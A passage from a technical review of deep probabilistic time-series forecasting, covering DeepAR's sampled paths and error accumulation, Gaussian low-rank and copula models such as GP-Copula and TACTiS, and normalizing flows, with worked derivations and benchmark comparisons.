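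The network outputs a distribution for only one number at a time, with no correlation parameter anywhere. The dependence between steps comes entirely from the feedback. A two-step stand-in for the network shows how. Let $y_1$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$y_2=0.8\,y_1+\varepsilon,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)=1,$$

with $\varepsilon$ independent of $y_1$. On a path where the first draw is 1.5, the second distribution has its centre at 1.2. On a path where the first draw is −1.5, the centre is −1.2. High first values therefore tend to precede high second values, with a covariance of 0.8. The variance of $y_2$ is $0.64+1=1.64$, so the two-step total has variance

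$$1+1.64+2\times0.8=4.24.$$

Now suppose we shuffle the sampled values of $y_2$ among the paths. Each step still has the same set of samples, so both marginals are unchanged. But the two values on a path are now independent, and the variance of the total falls to $1+1.64=2.64$. If both values are Gaussian, the true total will exceed the shuffled forecast's 95% quantile about 10% of the time, twice as often as intended.

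### Each series gets its own separate future

DeepAR feeds each sampled value back only into its own series, so it still draws the futures of different series independently. This is its central limitation as a joint forecaster. If an unexpected storm keeps customers away from two shops in the same town, sales at both will fall together. But DeepAR draws path 17 for the first shop independently of path 17 for the second, so when the two are added, high sales at one shop offset low sales at the other too often.

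DeepAR learns from many series but shares only its weights between them, so it does not model the dependence between series. The two are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues, for example, cite work on the value of modelling dependence between streams of calls to a call centre, and then say that DeepAR considers such dependencies by design. Later models add this dependence by giving all the series a joint output distribution at each step.

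### What the 2017 experiments found

Salinas and colleagues drew 200 paths for each forecast. On sales data, they scored the 50% and 90% quantiles with $\rho$-risk, where $\rho$ is the quantile level. For the 90% quantile, this measure penalizes a unit of demand above the forecast nine times as heavily as a unit below it. It adds these penalties over all products and divides by total sales. Several of the scored quantities were total sales over consecutive steps, so the evaluation depended partly on the joint distribution over time, unlike an average of CRPS over single steps.

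The table gives DeepAR's risk divided by that of the strongest earlier method, averaged over both quantiles and the different time spans.

| Data | Number of series | Average relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly sales of car parts | 1,046 | 0.94 |
| Weekly Amazon sales, subset | 39,700 | 0.77 |
| Weekly Amazon sales | 534,884 | 0.85 |

The gains on the Amazon data are substantial, but they combine the effects of shared training, a flexible network and the treatment of scale, because the earlier methods fitted each series separately. Salinas and colleagues partly separated these effects with two simpler recurrent models. One used a Gaussian output and did markedly worse on these count data. The other used a negative binomial output but had neither scaling nor weighted sampling. It was less accurate than DeepAR on the Amazon data but about as accurate on car parts, where sales differ less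 between series.

They also ran the shuffling experiment on the subset of Amazon sales, exchanging samples between paths at each step. For a single step it made no difference, as it must. Over nine steps, the shuffled forecast of total sales was less well calibrated and its 0.9-risk was 10% higher. This is direct evidence that the sampled paths had captured useful dependence over time. The 10% increase is also a rough measure of how much ignoring that dependence worsens the forecast, for one retailer and one span.

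### A fixed family for each step

A Gaussian output has a single peak, whatever the state of the network. Suppose a shop sells 100 units on the half of days when a supplier delivers, and none on the others. The maximum-likelihood Gaussian has mean 50 and standard deviation 50. It puts 38% of its probability between 25 and 75, although sales are never in that range. If DeepAR draws 60, it feeds the network a value that never occurs in the data.

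The restriction applies to the distribution of each step given the earlier ones, so distributions further ahead can have other shapes. If a high draw leads the network to forecast a boom and a low draw leads it to forecast a slump, the sampled paths may split into two groups. The marginal distribution a week later can then have two peaks, even though every one-step distribution has one.

*FinStressTS* tests how much the choice of family can matter by comparing six probabilistic models on artificial financial series generated in 30 known settings. The models forecast only one step ahead, so feedback did not affect the results. DeepAR with a Gaussian output had the best CRPS in 24 settings. It did especially well when volatility came in clusters, because a Gaussian whose standard deviation changes over time closely matches the process that generated those series. It also needed less data than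 the more flexible models.

The results changed when the series were mostly quiet with occasional jumps. TSFlow, a flow-based model that can represent more distribution shapes, beat DeepAR in three of the five such settings. With heavy-tailed jumps, its CRPS was 0.81, against 1.05 for DeepAR. TSFlow also overtook DeepAR in some settings where the market switched between regimes. A more suitable distribution, such as one that reserves some probability for exact zeros, could fix part of this without a new architecture. But the user has to know which distribution to choose, and Jung and colleagues concluded that researchers had studied this choice too little.

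### Do the errors build up?

With teacher forcing, the network receives true past values in training but its own samples in forecasting. *Generalization in Generation* (2019), a paper about autoregressive sequence models, calls this possible discrepancy "exposure bias" and links it to the worry that early mistakes compound.

The stand-in model shows how a small error can grow. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.8, the network has learned 0.9, and the last observed value is 0. The one-step forecast is exactly right. After ten steps, the true standard deviation is 1.66, but the forecast standard deviation is 2.15, which is 30% too large.

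How fast errors can grow depends on whether the process amplifies them. *LeapTS* (2026) gives a worst-case bound for recursive forecasts. If one step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ and multiplies existing errors by at most $\lambda$, the error after $H$ steps is at most

$$\epsilon\,\frac{\lambda^H-1}{\lambda-1}.$$

With $\lambda=1.1$ and 24 steps, this is about 88 times the one-step error. With $\lambda=0.8$, the sum never exceeds five times the one-step error, however long the horizon. The paper compares this with a bound for models that forecast all steps directly, but that bound is the direct model's unknown error, so the comparison can't show which approach is better.

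For probabilities, the error bound grows only with the square root of the horizon. Let $\delta$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the forecast distribution for one step, given true past values. By the chain rule, the divergence between the joint distributions over $H$ steps is $H\delta$. Maximum likelihood with teacher forcing is meant to minimize this divergence, so training on true values is a sound way to learn the joint distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, the forecast probability of any event is off by at most $\sqrt{H\delta/2}$. If $\delta=0.005$, the limit is 5 percentage points for one step and 20 points for 16 steps. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) gives a bound with the same square-root growth for its own recursive model. This is consistent with the geometric bound on forecast values, because their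 errors can be arbitrarily large, while an error in a probability is at most 1.

These are only upper limits. Salinas and colleagues saw no harm from the feedback in their experiments. They also tried scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the true inputs with the model's own draws during training, and found that it slowed convergence without significantly improving accuracy.

Some later work suggests otherwise. *Robust recurrent network model for intermittent time-series forecasting* (Jeon and Seong, 2022) describes the entry that came third in the accuracy challenge of the M5 sales forecasting competition, which modified DeepAR to train on sampled values instead of actual past sales. Such training can evidently work very well, but the entry also combined several models, so we can't tell from its ranking how much the change contributed. *A Policy Gradient-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Method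 for Time Series Prediction* (2024) reports that teacher forcing did not consistently beat training on the model's own predictions, and attributes this to exposure bias. However, where training on predictions did better, its advantage shrank at longer horizons, which is odd if the benefit came from learning to cope with accumulated errors.

Other studies found little harm. *SutraNets* (2023) splits a long series into interleaved sub-series, partly to reduce error accumulation. The model's lead over an ordinary autoregressive model was expected to widen with the horizon, but on electricity and traffic data it was already large in the first 24 hours. The paper also reports that errors accumulated only "to a small extent" from one sub-series to the next.

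The main alternative is to forecast each future step directly. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) notes that separate outputs for each step keep errors from accumulating but ignore the coherence between steps. Direct forecasts aren't always more accurate. In *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, a direct version of the model did worse than recursive simulation at every horizon. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that recursion had lower test error on a standard data set, though its results varied more between runs and the horizon was only two steps.

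Error accumulation seems to be a real but often modest problem for models trained on plenty of similar data. It matters more when the process amplifies errors or when nobody can retrain the model. *Closing the Loop* (2026) treats it as unsolved for language models used as forecasters with frozen weights. Most of these studies measured the accuracy of single values, so they provide little evidence on whether the sampled paths have the right dependence. A user can check the dependence by comparing the spread of weekly totals in the paths with the errors in past weeks.

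### Computing time and rare events

The $H$ steps of a path must run in order, because each step uses the previous draw. The $S$ paths and the different series can run in parallel, so the delay depends mainly on the horizon length. This delay is short for a small recurrent network. Besher and colleagues timed forecasts of 24 hourly values for 963 traffic sensors, with 100 paths, on one graphics processor. DeepAR took 0.2 seconds, the diffusion model TimeGrad 16 seconds and the pretrained model Chronos-2 about 11 minutes. DeepAR is therefore fast enough to draw thousands of paths in many applications.

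Tail estimates often need that many. *ProtoFlow* describes 100 samples as standard for evaluation. An event with a true probability of 1% will be absent from all 100 paths 37% of the time, and from all 200 paths 13% of the time. Estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 paths. Tail quantiles are also imprecise. With 200 paths from a Gaussian, the standard error of the 99% quantile is 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for the median.

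The worst path in a sample is an especially poor measure of risk because it depends on the number of paths drawn. For a Gaussian, the highest of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is 3.9.

### How DeepAR is used and where it ranks

DeepAR is now used mainly as a baseline and a practical tool. Open-source forecasting libraries include it, among them Darts, which Besher and colleagues used. Planners can pass its sampled paths directly to an optimizer, as Wang and colleagues did for production planning. When they planned against a predicted worst case, DeepAR's improvement over a first-order autoregressive model rose to 56%.

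DeepAR's accuracy relative to other models varies widely. Jung and colleagues tested four probabilistic models on shop sales and found that DeepAR had the best quantile loss, at 0.132 against 0.152 for the next best. An ordinary feed-forward network, which gave only point forecasts, had lower average errors than DeepAR on both of their point measures.

*Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) compares 16 methods, none of them pretrained, on GIFT-Eval, a large collection of forecasting tasks. The table shows DeepAR's rank by CRPS in that comparison and in the tests by Besher and colleagues, which included pretrained models.

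| Data | Source | DeepAR's place |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, all domains | *Empirical Gaussian Processes* | 6th of 16 |
| GIFT-Eval, sales | *Empirical Gaussian Processes* | 3rd of 16 |
| GIFT-Eval, economics and finance | *Empirical Gaussian Processes* | 10th of 16 |
| Monthly airline passengers | Besher and colleagues | 8th of 13 |
| Hourly traffic, 963 sensors | Besher and colleagues | 9th of 13 |
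| Daily COVID-19 cases, 11 Belgian provinces | Besher and colleagues | 3rd of 16 |

DeepAR still does well on sales, the kind of data it was designed for. The last three rows are weak evidence, because each comes from a single training run with default settings and one forecast window. On GIFT-Eval as a whole, transformers trained on the same data clearly outperform DeepAR. PatchTST is first among them, with an average rank of 3.1 against DeepAR's 7.7. *$t_0$* shows that pretrained models now lead that benchmark.

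All these rankings use the CRPS of single values, so DeepAR's ability to produce joint paths doesn't affect its rank. Its rank could be quite different in a contest based on weekly or monthly totals.

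## Adding dependence between series with Gaussian covariances and copulas

DeepAR lacks dependence between series. The obvious way to add it is to have the network output one joint distribution for all $D$ values at each time step. If that distribution is Gaussian, the network outputs a vector of means $\boldsymbol\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\boldsymbol\Sigma$, whose off-diagonal entries describe how the series vary together. Sampling works as in DeepAR, except that the program draws all $D$ values jointly.

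### The cost of a full covariance matrix

For 1,000 series, a covariance matrix has 1,000 variances and 499,500 distinct covariances, and the network has to produce all of them at every step. With 40 hidden units, the output layer alone needs about 20 million weights. Training also has to evaluate the Gaussian log-likelihood, which is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\Big[\log|\boldsymbol\Sigma|+(\mathbf y-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf y-\boldsymbol\mu)\Big].$$

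Computing the determinant and the inverse requires on the order of $D^3$ operations, or a billion for 1,000 series. The network can instead output a Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix $\mathbf L$ with $\boldsymbol\Sigma=\mathbf L\mathbf L^\top$. Computing the likelihood then takes about $D^2$ operations, but the network still has to output half a million numbers.

A full covariance matrix is practical for a handful of variables. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, forecast five weather variables at each of 96 Korean stations with a network that trains in about two minutes on one processor thread. Setting the learned correlations to zero while keeping the variances raised the negative log-likelihood by 2.3 to 4.6 per station. A fixed correlation matrix also did worse than the learned one, so it helps to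 let the correlations change with the weather.

Yi and Seo also show that a numerical safeguard can distort a covariance forecast. Their model holds the diagonal of $\mathbf L$ above a small floor to keep the matrix valid. Station pressure and sea-level pressure are almost perfectly correlated, so the true uncertainty about their difference is tiny. The floor made the predicted variance of that difference 10.5 times the mean squared error one hour ahead. When they had the network forecast the difference directly, the ratio was between 1.0 and 1.3.

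### A few shared factors

For hundreds of series, most models assume that a few shared factors cause the dependence. Each value is then

$$y_i=\mu_i+\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_{ik}f_k+\sqrt{d_i}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where the $r$ factors $f_k$ and the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. The loading $v_{ik}$ is the strength of factor $k$'s effect on series $i$. Two series covary only through the factors, with covariance $\sum_k v_{ik}v_{jk}$, while the noise adds $d_i$ to the variance of series $i$ alone. In matrix form this is a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank $r$:

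$$\boldsymbol\Sigma=\boldsymbol\Delta+\mathbf V\mathbf V^\top,\qquad \boldsymbol\Delta=\operatorname{diag}(d_1,\dots,d_D),$$

where $\mathbf V$ holds the loadings and has $D$ rows and $r$ columns. Two standard identities then avoid the large inverse and determinant:

$$\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}=\boldsymbol\Delta^{-1}-\boldsymbol\Delta^{-1}\mathbf V\mathbf C^{-1}\mathbf V^\top\boldsymbol\Delta^{-1},\qquad |\boldsymbol\Sigma|=|\mathbf C|\,|\boldsymbol\Delta|,\qquad \mathbf C=\mathbf I+\mathbf V^\top\boldsymbol\Delta^{-1}\mathbf V.$$

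The only matrix left to factorize is $\mathbf C$, which is $r \times r$. The table compares the two forms for 1,000 series and 10 factors.

| | Full covariance | Diagonal plus rank 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to output per step | 500,500 | 11,000 |
| Operations for the likelihood, in order of magnitude | $D^3$ = 1,000,000,000 | $Dr^2+r^3$ = 101,000 |

One factor is enough in the earlier example of 100 series with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair. Setting every loading to 3.16 and every $d_i$ to 90 reproduces the covariance matrix exactly. But the form is poorly suited to local dependence. If 1,000 series consist of 500 separate correlated pairs, an exact match needs 500 factors.

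More factors don't always help, even when there is enough compute for them. Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues (2019) varied the number of factors (the rank) for 370 electricity series in *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes*. The negative log-likelihood on test data fell from −291 with one factor to −342 with 32, then rose to −238 with 256. It kept falling on the training data because the high-rank model had started to fit accidental correlations.

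The low-rank form is now used well beyond recurrent networks. Li and colleagues, for example, use it to correlate the noise in a diffusion model.

### Copulas and the GP-Copula model

A Gaussian output also makes every marginal Gaussian, which fits skewed data such as sales or page views poorly. A copula avoids this by describing the dependence separately from the marginals. Suppose one shop sells more than 40 umbrellas on 10% of days and another sells more than 300 on 10% of days. If the shops' sales are independent, both exceed these numbers on 1% of days. If their highest-selling days always coincide, both do so on 10% of days. Each shop's sales distribution is the same in both cases, and only the copula differs.

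To obtain the copula, replace each value by its percentile rank, $u_i=F_i(y_i)$, where $F_i$ is the marginal cumulative distribution function. Each rank is uniform between 0 and 1, and the copula is the joint distribution of the ranks. For continuous data, the joint density is the product of the copula's density $c$ and the marginal densities $f_i$:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_D)=c\big(F_1(y_1),\dots,F_D(y_D)\big)\prod_{i=1}^{D}f_i(y_i).$$

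A Gaussian copula has the dependence of a multivariate Gaussian but allows each series to have any marginal distribution. If the correlation in that Gaussian is 0.5, both shops would have a top-10% day on about 3.2% of days.

GP-Copula, the model that Salinas and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds this into a recurrent forecaster. It produces a path as follows:

1. For each series, estimate $F_i$ from the last 100 observations and convert each value to $x_i=\Phi^{-1}(F_i(y_i))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. A value at the 90th percentile becomes 1.28, whether it was 40 umbrellas or 300.
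2. Run the recurrent network on the converted values. For each series it outputs a mean, a noise variance and 10 loadings for the next step.
3. Draw all the series together from the resulting low-rank Gaussian.
4. Convert each draw back with $y_i=F_i^{-1}(\Phi(x_i))$, feed the draws into the network and repeat from step 2.

The conversion puts series of very different sizes on one scale, but it assumes that the distribution of each series is stable. Salinas and colleagues note that a trend violates this assumption and suggest removing the trend first. An empirical distribution also gives no probability to values above the largest one observed, so forecasting a record high requires a rule for extrapolating.

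GP-Copula runs the same small network on each series separately, which keeps its size independent of the number of series. Any subset of the variables in a multivariate Gaussian is also Gaussian, so training can use random groups of 20 series. The main alternative, Vec-LSTM, is a single network that reads all the series as one vector. For 963 traffic sensors, GP-Copula's design has 44,000 parameters, against 1.1 million for Vec-LSTM with a low-rank output and 38 million with a full covariance matrix. However, GP-Copula's hidden state for each series depends only on that series' past, so it can't use a traffic jam at one sensor to predict a jam at the next sensor half an hour later, which Vec-LSTM can do in principle.

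The forecasting library GluonTS includes low-rank Vec-LSTM under the name DeepVAR, and GP-Copula as GPVar.

### What the 2019 tests found

Salinas and colleagues compared these designs on six data sets with 8 to 2,000 series. The table gives each model's average error and size as multiples of GP-Copula's. Mean scaling is DeepAR's method of dividing each series by its average.

| Network | Data conversion | Output distribution | CRPS | CRPS-sum | Parameters |
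|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec-LSTM | Mean scaling | Independent series | 1.4 | 1.4 | 13.9 |
| Vec-LSTM | Mean scaling | Full covariance | 22.5 | 37.6 | 103.4 |
| Vec-LSTM | Copula | Low-rank | 1.1 | 1.7 | 20.3 |
| One network per series, shared weights | Mean scaling | Low-rank | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| GP-Copula | Copula | Low-rank | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The full covariance matrix gave no results on the three largest data sets because training ran out of memory or diverged. Vec-LSTM with independent outputs did surprisingly well on the CRPS-sum. Its draws are independent at the first step, but it feeds them all into one hidden state, so the series become dependent from the second step on.

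The averages exaggerate the benefit of the copula conversion, because most of the gap between 3.4 and 1.0 comes from Wikipedia page views. On that dataset, the CRPS-sum was 1.483 with mean scaling and 0.086 with the copula. The two methods scored about the same on electricity, traffic and taxi data. Modelling the dependence made little difference to forecasts of individual series, and DeepAR had a slightly better CRPS than GP-Copula on exchange rates and taxi trips.

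Small score differences between models are weak evidence that one is better, because re-implementing a model can change its score. When Salinas and colleagues re-implemented GP-Copula in GluonTS, its CRPS-sum improved from 0.078 to 0.050 on traffic and worsened from 0.337 to 0.404 on solar power.

### Errors that persist from one step to the next

GP-Copula draws its factors afresh at each step. This is correct if the network has extracted everything useful from the past, but a missing covariate, such as an unrecorded road closure, can make forecasts too high for hours. Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors*, let the factors persist. If $\boldsymbol\eta_t$ is the vector of forecast errors at time $t$, their model gives

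$$\operatorname{Cov}(\boldsymbol\eta_s,\boldsymbol\eta_t)=c_{st}\,\mathbf V_s\mathbf V_t^\top\qquad(s\neq t),$$

where $c_{st}$ is the correlation between a factor's values at the two times. The network chooses it at each step by mixing several curves that decay at different speeds.

The model can then use recent errors to correct the next forecast. Suppose a series has errors with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 from one step to the next. If the last forecast was 10 too low, the model raises the next one by 5 and reduces its standard deviation to 8.7. Later in the horizon, it makes the same correction using the errors it has sampled.

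Zheng and Sun tested this on nine data sets. The average CRPS-sum fell by 13.8% for GPVar and 6.9% for a transformer, but the results varied widely. GPVar's score fell by more than half on Wikipedia data but rose by 72% on exchange rates, while the transformer's rose by 37% on traffic. The CRPS-sum doesn't measure whether forecasts of totals over several steps improved. The model gives all the factors the same correlation over time and allows only positive correlations, so it can't represent errors that tend to alternate in sign.

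*Teger* (Moghadas, Rodrigo Bonet and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed road graph of the sensors to this kind of covariance and updates the variances from recent errors. On four traffic data sets, the model had a lower CRPS-sum than a version with only temporal correlation in 46 of 48 settings, by 11% on average.

Teger can also be fitted to the errors of a pretrained forecaster without retraining it, which would help users of models that give only marginal distributions. On traffic counts in Brussels, Teger lowered the CRPS-sum of Chronos by 3.4% and that of Chronos-2 by 1.8%. The ordinary CRPS of Chronos-2 fell by more, 3.7%, so better marginals may explain much of its gain.

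### Joint extremes under a Gaussian copula

Moghadas and colleagues acknowledge that a low-rank Gaussian can't express heavy tails. A copula conversion can give each series heavy tails, but it leaves the dependence between extremes Gaussian. Take two standard Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$. If the first equals a high value $z$, the second has mean $\rho z$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. To reach $z$ as well, it must exceed its mean by

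$$\frac{z-\rho z}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}=z\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}$$

standard deviations. For any correlation below 1 this grows with $z$, so the more extreme the first value, the less likely the second is to match it. In the limit the probability is zero, a property called asymptotic tail independence.

Unlike a Gaussian copula, a Student-t copula multiplies all the Gaussian draws by one shared random scale, so an unusually large scale makes every series extreme together. The table gives the probability that one series exceeds a high percentile given that another does. Both copulas have a correlation of 0.5, and the t copula has 4 degrees of freedom.

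| Percentile | Independent series | Gaussian copula | Student-t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 99th | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The copulas are fairly close at the 95th percentile but differ fivefold at the 99.9th. A thousand days of data contain about one day beyond the 99.9th percentile, so they provide little evidence about which copula is right. An investor whose assets may all crash together therefore has to choose a copula largely by assumption.

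Useful correlations may not help with forecasting rare combinations. Yi and Seo tested weather forecasts of a joint hot and dry event that occurs about 0.5% of the time, using the Brier score, the mean squared error of a forecast probability. From 6 to 48 hours ahead, replacing the learned correlations improved the score by 1.4% to 4.2%. Tail independence is one possible reason, though the differences are small.

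### Learned copulas: TACTiS and TACTiS-2

A network can also learn the copula's shape from data. *TACTiS* (Drouin, Marcotte and Chapados, 2022) uses a transformer that treats each past or future value as a separate item with its own time stamp, so the series can be observed at different times. Its copula covers all $D\times H$ future values jointly, so it includes dependence over time as well as across series.

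The model first gives each future value a marginal distribution, represented by a flexible increasing curve. It then draws the percentile ranks one at a time. The first rank is uniform, and each later one comes from a histogram between 0 and 1. The network computes the histogram's bar heights using attention over the observed values and the ranks already drawn. If the first shop's rank is 0.97, the histogram for the second might put 40% of its probability in the top tenth. The model then converts the ranks to values through the marginals. With 370 series and 24 steps, one path takes 8,880 sequential draws, compared with 24 joint draws for GP-Copula.

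When the two parts are trained together, a marginal curve that gives too little probability to high sales can be offset by histograms that favour high ranks. The joint density is then correct, but the ranks aren't uniform, so the learned function isn't a copula. Drouin and colleagues prevent this by training on random orderings of the values, since only a valid copula gives the same density in every order. But $n$ values have $n!$ orderings, so training covers only a tiny fraction of them when $n$ is large.

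In *TACTiS-2*, Ashok, Marcotte and colleagues (2023) replace the random orderings with two training stages. They first train the marginals as if all the values were independent, then freeze them and train the copula. They prove that this gives a valid copula, given unlimited data and model capacity. TACTiS-2 took two to six times less computation than TACTiS and gave a better likelihood on all five of their data sets.

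The table shows the CRPS-sum from their tests, which also included the diffusion model TimeGrad and TempFlow, a normalizing flow.

| Data | GPVar | TempFlow | TimeGrad | TACTiS | TACTiS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.067 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| US economic indicators | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.094 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Air quality | 0.290 | 0.250 | 0.326 | 0.237 | 0.234 |
| Solar power | 0.254 | 0.507 | 0.540 | 0.311 | 0.240 |
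| Traffic | 0.145 | 0.242 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.078 |

TACTiS-2 also had the best average rank on the CRPS and the energy score, so its lead doesn't depend on the weaknesses of the CRPS-sum. GPVar, which uses a simple Gaussian copula, came third on all three scores, ahead of both the flow and the diffusion model. On solar power, GPVar's CRPS-sum was within the standard error of the best.

These learned copulas don't solve the problem of joint extremes. In a histogram with $B$ equal bins, the density can't exceed $B$, so the chance of a rank above the 99.9th percentile is at most $0.001B$, whatever the values of the other series. With 20 bins the limit is 2%, less than the 5% given by the Gaussian copula in the table above. Using more bins raises the limit but leaves less training data for each bin.

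### A diffusion copula for market crashes

Huk, Wang and Bresar (2026), in *Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas*, focus on joint extremes. They argue that diffusion models trained end to end have a "normality bias", in which using a single objective for the whole joint distribution makes the marginals less accurate and the forecasts underestimate tail risk.

Their model learns the marginals and the copula separately. For the marginals, a recurrent network takes an asset's last 14 returns and outputs a mixture of nine distributions, three of them heavy-tailed Student-t distributions. For the copula, they convert the ranks to a Gaussian scale and add noise in stages that gradually remove the dependence but leave each marginal unchanged. A classifier learns to recognize how much noise a sample contains. By Bayes' rule, the copula density is the classifier's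 probability for "no noise" divided by its probability for "fully independent". To sample, the model starts from independent noise and uses the classifier's gradients to restore the dependence.

Huk and colleagues tested the model on ten-minute returns of nine cryptocurrencies from the first nine months of 2022, forecasting one step ahead. The baselines were two diffusion models, CSDI and TMDM.

| Measure | Diffusion copula | CSDI | TMDM |
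|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all times | 0.001756 | 0.001643 | 0.001662 |
| CRPS, when more than two assets had extreme returns | 0.00322 | 0.00361 | 0.00372 |
| Share of returns above 0.5% that the model also predicted to be above 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The paper describes the new model as a close second on overall CRPS, but the model comes last in the paper's own table, 7% behind CSDI. At times of joint extremes, the new model's CRPS was 11% better than CSDI's. That comparison favours wide forecasts because it selects times by their outcomes, so a forecaster who always predicted turmoil would also do well. The calibration plots are better evidence of a bias, since they show that both baselines had tails that were too thin. But results from two models on one volatile market are not enough to establish a general fault of end-to-end diffusion.

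The test provides even less evidence about the copula, because CRPS depends only on the marginals and the heavy-tailed mixtures could account for the improvement. The new model gave simultaneous extremes a higher probability than the baselines did, but heavier marginal tails would raise that probability too. The copula also stays the same in calm and turbulent markets, whereas GP-Copula's correlations can change at every step. Huk and colleagues report no joint log-likelihood, energy score or variogram score. They also don't compare their copula with a Gaussian or Student-t copula on the same marginals, a comparison that would show how much the diffusion part adds.

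## Normalizing flows: an exact density for all series at once

GP-Copula transforms each series with its own function, fits a Gaussian to the results and converts samples from it back to the original scale. A normalizing flow also lets the transformation of one series depend on the values of the others, so the dependence between series does not have to be Gaussian. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) describes copulas as rudimentary flows for this reason.

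A flow is an invertible, differentiable function $f$ that turns the $D$ values at one time step, $\mathbf y$, into $D$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, $\mathbf z=f(\mathbf y)$. We can use $f$ to compute the exact density of an observed outcome, and $f^{-1}$ to turn Gaussian noise into a sample.

### The change-of-variables formula

Take a single value first, and suppose that $f$ is increasing. The outcomes between $y$ and $y+dy$ are exactly those whose noise lies between $f(y)$ and $f(y)+f'(y)\,dy$. The two intervals must hold the same probability, so $p_Y(y)\,dy=p_Z(f(y))\,f'(y)\,dy$. Dividing by $dy$, and taking the absolute value to allow for decreasing functions, gives

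$$p_Y(y)=p_Z\big(f(y)\big)\,\big|f'(y)\big|.$$

For example, $z=\ln y$ suits a skewed quantity that is always positive. The outcome $y=2$ corresponds to noise of $z=0.693$, where the standard Gaussian density is 0.314. The derivative of $\ln y$ at $y=2$ is $1/2$, so the density of the outcome is $0.314 \times 1/2 = 0.157$.

With $D$ values, the Jacobian matrix $\mathbf J$ replaces the derivative. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial z_i/\partial y_j$. The function turns a tiny box around $\mathbf y$ into a tiny slanted box, and the ratio of their volumes is $|\det\mathbf J|$. The same argument then gives

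$$\log p_Y(\mathbf y)=\log p_Z\big(f(\mathbf y)\big)+\log\big|\det\mathbf J(\mathbf y)\big|.$$

Training maximizes this quantity over past data. If $f$ is a sequence of layers, their log-determinants add, so a modeller can build a complicated flow from simple layers. But computing the determinant of an arbitrary matrix takes about $D^3$ operations, the same obstacle as with a full covariance matrix. Most of the design work therefore goes into layers whose determinants are quick to compute.

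### Coupling layers

Real NVP, a flow first developed for images, uses coupling layers. Each layer leaves the first $d$ values alone, then rescales and shifts the rest by amounts that depend on those first values:

$$\mathbf z_{1:d}=\mathbf y_{1:d},\qquad \mathbf z_{d+1:D}=\mathbf y_{d+1:D}\odot\exp\big(\mathbf s(\mathbf y_{1:d})\big)+\mathbf t(\mathbf y_{1:d}).$$

Here $\odot$ denotes element-by-element multiplication, and $\mathbf s$ and $\mathbf t$ are ordinary neural networks. To invert the layer, the program recomputes $\mathbf s$ and $\mathbf t$ from the unchanged values, subtracts the shift and divides by the scale, so it never has to invert the networks.

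The first $d$ outputs don't depend on the later inputs, so the upper right block of the Jacobian is zero:

$$\mathbf J=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf I&\mathbf 0\\ \ast&\operatorname{diag}(\exp\mathbf s)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so the log-determinant is just the sum of the scale exponents.

Here is one layer worked by hand. Let $\mathbf y=(1,2)$, and suppose that for a first value of 1 the networks output a scale exponent of $\ln 2$ and a shift of $-3$. The first value stays at 1, and the second becomes $2\times2-3=1$, so $\mathbf z=(1,1)$. The Jacobian is

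$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\c&2\end{pmatrix},$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the second output reacts to the first value. Its determinant is 2 whatever $c$ is, and the log-density is

$$-\ln(2\pi)-\tfrac12(1^2+1^2)+\ln2\approx-2.14.$$

Running the layer backwards from noise of $(1,1)$ gives a first value of 1 and a second of $(1+3)/2=2$, the original outcome.

The networks $\mathbf s$ and $\mathbf t$ create the dependence between the series. With a scale exponent of 0 and a shift of $-0.8\,y_1$, sampling gives $y_2=0.8\,y_1+z_2$, and the two series have a correlation of 0.62. A multivariate Gaussian can also represent this linear dependence. If the scale exponent instead falls as $y_1$ rises, the second series becomes more volatile as the first increases, which no multivariate Gaussian can represent.

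One coupling layer is quite limited because it leaves the first group of values Gaussian and gives each remaining value a Gaussian distribution conditional on that group. Modellers therefore stack several layers and alternate which values stay unchanged.

### Masked autoregressive layers

A masked autoregressive flow (MAF) lets each value depend on all the values before it in a fixed order:

$$z_i=y_i\exp\big(s_i(y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\big)+t_i(y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

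The output $z_i$ doesn't depend on any later value, so the Jacobian is again triangular and the log-determinant is again the sum of the $s_i$. A single network computes all the scales and shifts in one pass, so the density is fast to evaluate. A mask removes every connection from a value to its own scale and shift or to those of earlier values.

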